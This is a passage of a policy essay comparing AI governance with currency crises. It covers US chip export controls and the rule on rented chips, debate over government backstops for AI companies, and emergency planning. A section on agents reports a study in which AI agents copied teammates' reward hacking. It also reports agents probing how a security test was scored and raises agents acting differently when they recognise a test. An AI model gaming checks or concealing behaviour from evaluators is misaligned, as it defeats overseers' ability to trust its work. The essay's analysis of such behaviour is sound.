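A million chips for $12 billion is $12,000 each, so $4.6 billion would buy about 380,000, or four and a half months' supply for the three companies. Nvidia sold them in about ten weeks, so the buyers may have gained roughly two months. However, some of the chips went to other customers, and demand was growing anyway after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

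The sudden rule thus stopped most of the orders, at considerable cost to Nvidia, which had broken no law. In an earnings call transcribed by VectorShift, the company complained that it had received no grace period to sell its inventory, although the previous administration had approved the chip.

Surprise also works less well when repeated, as Japan found with its currency operations. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department announced tighter chip limits with 30 days' notice, then told Nvidia that they applied at once. By then Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips for 2024, according to Fortune (2023). Buyers began stockpiling before the next limits were announced. One Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that every major technology company in the country had been building up supplies of Nvidia's H20 chip.

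The Chinese government has faced the same problem. In late 2025 the Trump administration approved exports of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* relays a report from January 2026 that Beijing had asked companies to suspend their orders while it decided whether to allow the chip, to stop them from stockpiling before the decision.

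### The rule on rented chips

Companies also adapted to the content of the American rules, and officials then changed them.

| US rule | How companies responded | What the US did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: limits on the most powerful chips | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China to stay within the limits | Covered both chips in October 2023 |
| October 2023: tighter limits | Nvidia designed the H20, and Chinese companies rushed to order it | Required a licence for the H20 from 9 April 2025 |
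| All limits on shipping chips to China | Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in other countries | Restricted large-scale renting from 19 November 2026 |

A week before the latest rule took effect, Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve chips in foreign data centres. They feared new restrictions after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, and allegations of Chinese spying, which China denies. Middlemen for smugglers had also begun stockpiling processors. Reuters gave no amounts, and its sources described discussions and enquiries, not signed contracts. The rush probably did not cause the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, and the House of Representatives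 had already passed a bill on remote access in January.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule that requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It also requires a licence for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will divert them.

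Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold is equivalent to

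12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

That is very few compared with the tens of thousands that developers use to train a leading model.

Several details of the rule reduce the reward for acting early or splitting up a contract. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't train a large model by renting 700 chips at each of ten connected sites. It might still rent from ten unconnected operators to run models it has already trained. A data centre that began serving Chinese companies before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so a company that reserved a lot of capacity in mid-November may have gained only three months. A company that bought chips early can keep them. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which may not deter an operator that plans to buy no more American chips.

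Companies are already studying the threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows how quickly a published number begins to influence what companies build.

Thresholds for AI models could have similar effects. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and it gave developers two more years to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. A developer could stop training just below the limit to avoid the extra duties, or release a model early to get the extra time. There is no well-known case of either, but outsiders would struggle to detect one because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

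### Would governments rescue AI companies?

Lenders may also act in expectation of a rescue that nobody has promised. The Bank of England's November report describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's products.

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports a wider measure of just over $4 trillion, which adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit to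 existing debt. The Bank warns that trouble in one part of this network could spread, but it does not warn that lenders expect a rescue.

The argument about rescues began a year earlier, on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (quoted in Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Storyboard18 reported that Friar said a federal guarantee could reduce borrowing costs and let the company borrow more against its own money. She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one.

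Some arithmetic shows why a guarantee would be valuable. If borrowers default with probability *d* each year, lenders lose a share *L* of the loan when they do, and the government steps in with probability *q*, lenders need extra interest of about

*d* × *L* × (1 − *q*)

With *d* = 5% and *L* = 60%, lenders need 3% if they expect no rescue, but only 1.5% if they think a rescue has a 50% chance. On a $10 billion loan, that expectation saves the borrower $150 million a year, even if the government has never said anything about a rescue.

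A guarantee's effect on the amount of debt could matter more. If lenders will finance 70% of a data centre, owners with $3 billion can build $10 billion worth. If a guarantee raises the share to 90%, they can build $30 billion worth. If the data centres then lost a fifth of their value, lenders in the first case could still recover their $7 billion. In the second case, lenders would be owed $27 billion against assets worth $24 billion, and taxpayers would have to cover the $3 billion shortfall.

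Officials and executives quickly rejected the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not "have or want" guarantees for its data centres (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). The next day, officials ruled out a backstop (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the United States had at least five major developers of advanced models and that if one failed, others would replace it.

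Not everyone was convinced. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who called a backstop "not as insane as it sounds" if politicians really believe that the AI race with China is existential. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* described how OpenAI's infrastructure deals and partnerships across the American economy had begun to make its failure seem unthinkable.

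Sacks's argument is a good reason to let a single company fail, but it is much weaker if all five are in trouble at once. Governments find it hardest to refuse help then, as the theory of collective moral hazard predicts. AI developers depend on similar chips, customers and investors, so a joint failure is quite possible. The statements also predate the share-price falls of 2026, and none of them shows whether lenders are charging less because they expect help.

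A government could make its refusal to bail out investors more believable by deciding beforehand what it would protect. Unlike a bank's deposits, a data centre doesn't disappear when customers lose confidence in its owner. A new owner can buy it out of bankruptcy and keep it running. Officials who worry about losing computing power could pay to keep the machines on while shareholders and lenders take their losses. They would need a legal procedure for this before a crisis, and it would have to be fast, because chips lose value quickly and a slow bankruptcy would waste much of what they were trying to save.

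### Agents that copy one another

AI agents can also change their behaviour in response to checks on their work, but the best evidence so far shows them imitating one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. The habit carried over to new tasks.

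A trader who sells before a devaluation is predicting what the central bank will do next. Vaid's agents saw a teammate cheat and then cheated too. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, although an agent trying to predict the reviewer should have learned from the rejection that cheating didn't work. Perhaps the example simply showed the agents that a shortcut existed, whether or not the cheat was rejected.

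The best response depends on why agents cheat. If they were making a forward-looking bet, a credible announcement of stricter checks might stop them. Imitation spreads through contact, more like the sway of the Millennium Bridge than a run on a currency. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This suggests that separating agents and removing the first cheat from view could help, although it doesn't prove that these steps would be enough.

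AI agents may go beyond imitation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents in a security test had tried to learn how the test was scored. An agent that succeeds can adapt to a check before facing it, much as a bank can prepare for a stress test whose model it has seen. This would strengthen the case for keeping some of the test secret, since an agent doesn't need to know the scoring formula to do useful work.

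### Where the financial analogy fails

Everyone can watch a currency's price change by the minute. Large AI companies have share and bond prices, and grey-market prices give a rough idea of demand for banned chips. But no price shows whether a model is becoming harder to control, so officials may learn about the problem late, from the company responsible. Without a shared price to react to, people may also be less likely to panic, at least until the news gets out.

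Another difference is that a central bank can create unlimited amounts of its own currency, but nobody can quickly create more chips or electricity. If officials shut down a faulty model that thousands of firms rely on, they can offer those firms money but not necessarily a replacement. A promise of emergency computing power would therefore reward the first customers to ask, just as a currency peg with limited reserves rewards the first traders to sell.

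Financial losses are often reversible. France bought back its reserves in 1992, and Hong Kong sold its shares at a profit. But a developer can't recall a model that criminals have already copied, and deaths in an accident can't be reversed. Waiting to see whether the danger passes is therefore much riskier in an AI emergency than in a currency crisis. Export controls are partly reversible, because a government can later grant a licence it has refused but can't easily retrieve a chip that has left the country.

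Officials can usually assume that traders want money, so they can estimate how a higher cost will affect traders' behaviour. They can't predict an AI system's behaviour as confidently, but they can test it more thoroughly. A central bank can't rerun a currency crisis with a different policy, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of the same agent against several versions of a check. The results are reliable only if the agents don't behave differently when they recognise a test.

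Legal powers for AI emergencies are also less complete than those of central banks, which can usually lend within hours under existing law. A bill the House passed in January 2026 would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to chips, but the Senate had not voted on it by November. The department instead issued a rule under its existing power over the export and transfer of the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements are open to challenge. A measure that needs a new law also gives everyone months to prepare, so having the power in advance helps make a surprise possible.

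### Do emergency plans allow for reactions?

Published plans for AI emergencies mostly deal with accidents and attacks. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examine how the US government would handle an AI system that escapes control, foreign theft of a powerful model, and users who get a model's help with biological weapons. They draw on fields such as counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) focuses on detecting, escalating and containing such incidents. In its *AI Action Plan* (2025), the US government told agencies to add AI to their existing procedures for cyber incidents.

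None of the three appears to estimate how companies, customers or lenders would behave once they knew the plan. This omission matters because ordinary people, like traders, act before emergency measures begin. On 7 March 2020, Italian newspapers published a draft decree closing off Lombardy, and many people caught trains south that night, before the restrictions started.

The same problem could easily arise with incident reports. California requires the developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't order a suspension after a report, but an emergency plan might. If a suspension would cost a developer $100 million, the maximum penalty for hiding an incident would be 1% of the cost of reporting it. Lawsuits and reputational damage would narrow the gap, but the developer would still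 have a reason to decide that an incident was not critical.

Officials could reduce that incentive by suspending every model with the same fault, whether or not its developer had reported it, and letting models whose developers reported early return to service first. They could also show a draft plan to developers, cloud companies, large customers and lenders, and ask what each would do the day before it took effect. Participants might hide their intentions, as private AI systems might when a central bank questions them. But even partly honest answers could reveal that two hospitals are counting on the same spare computing capacity, or that a lender would withdraw its money at the first report of an incident.
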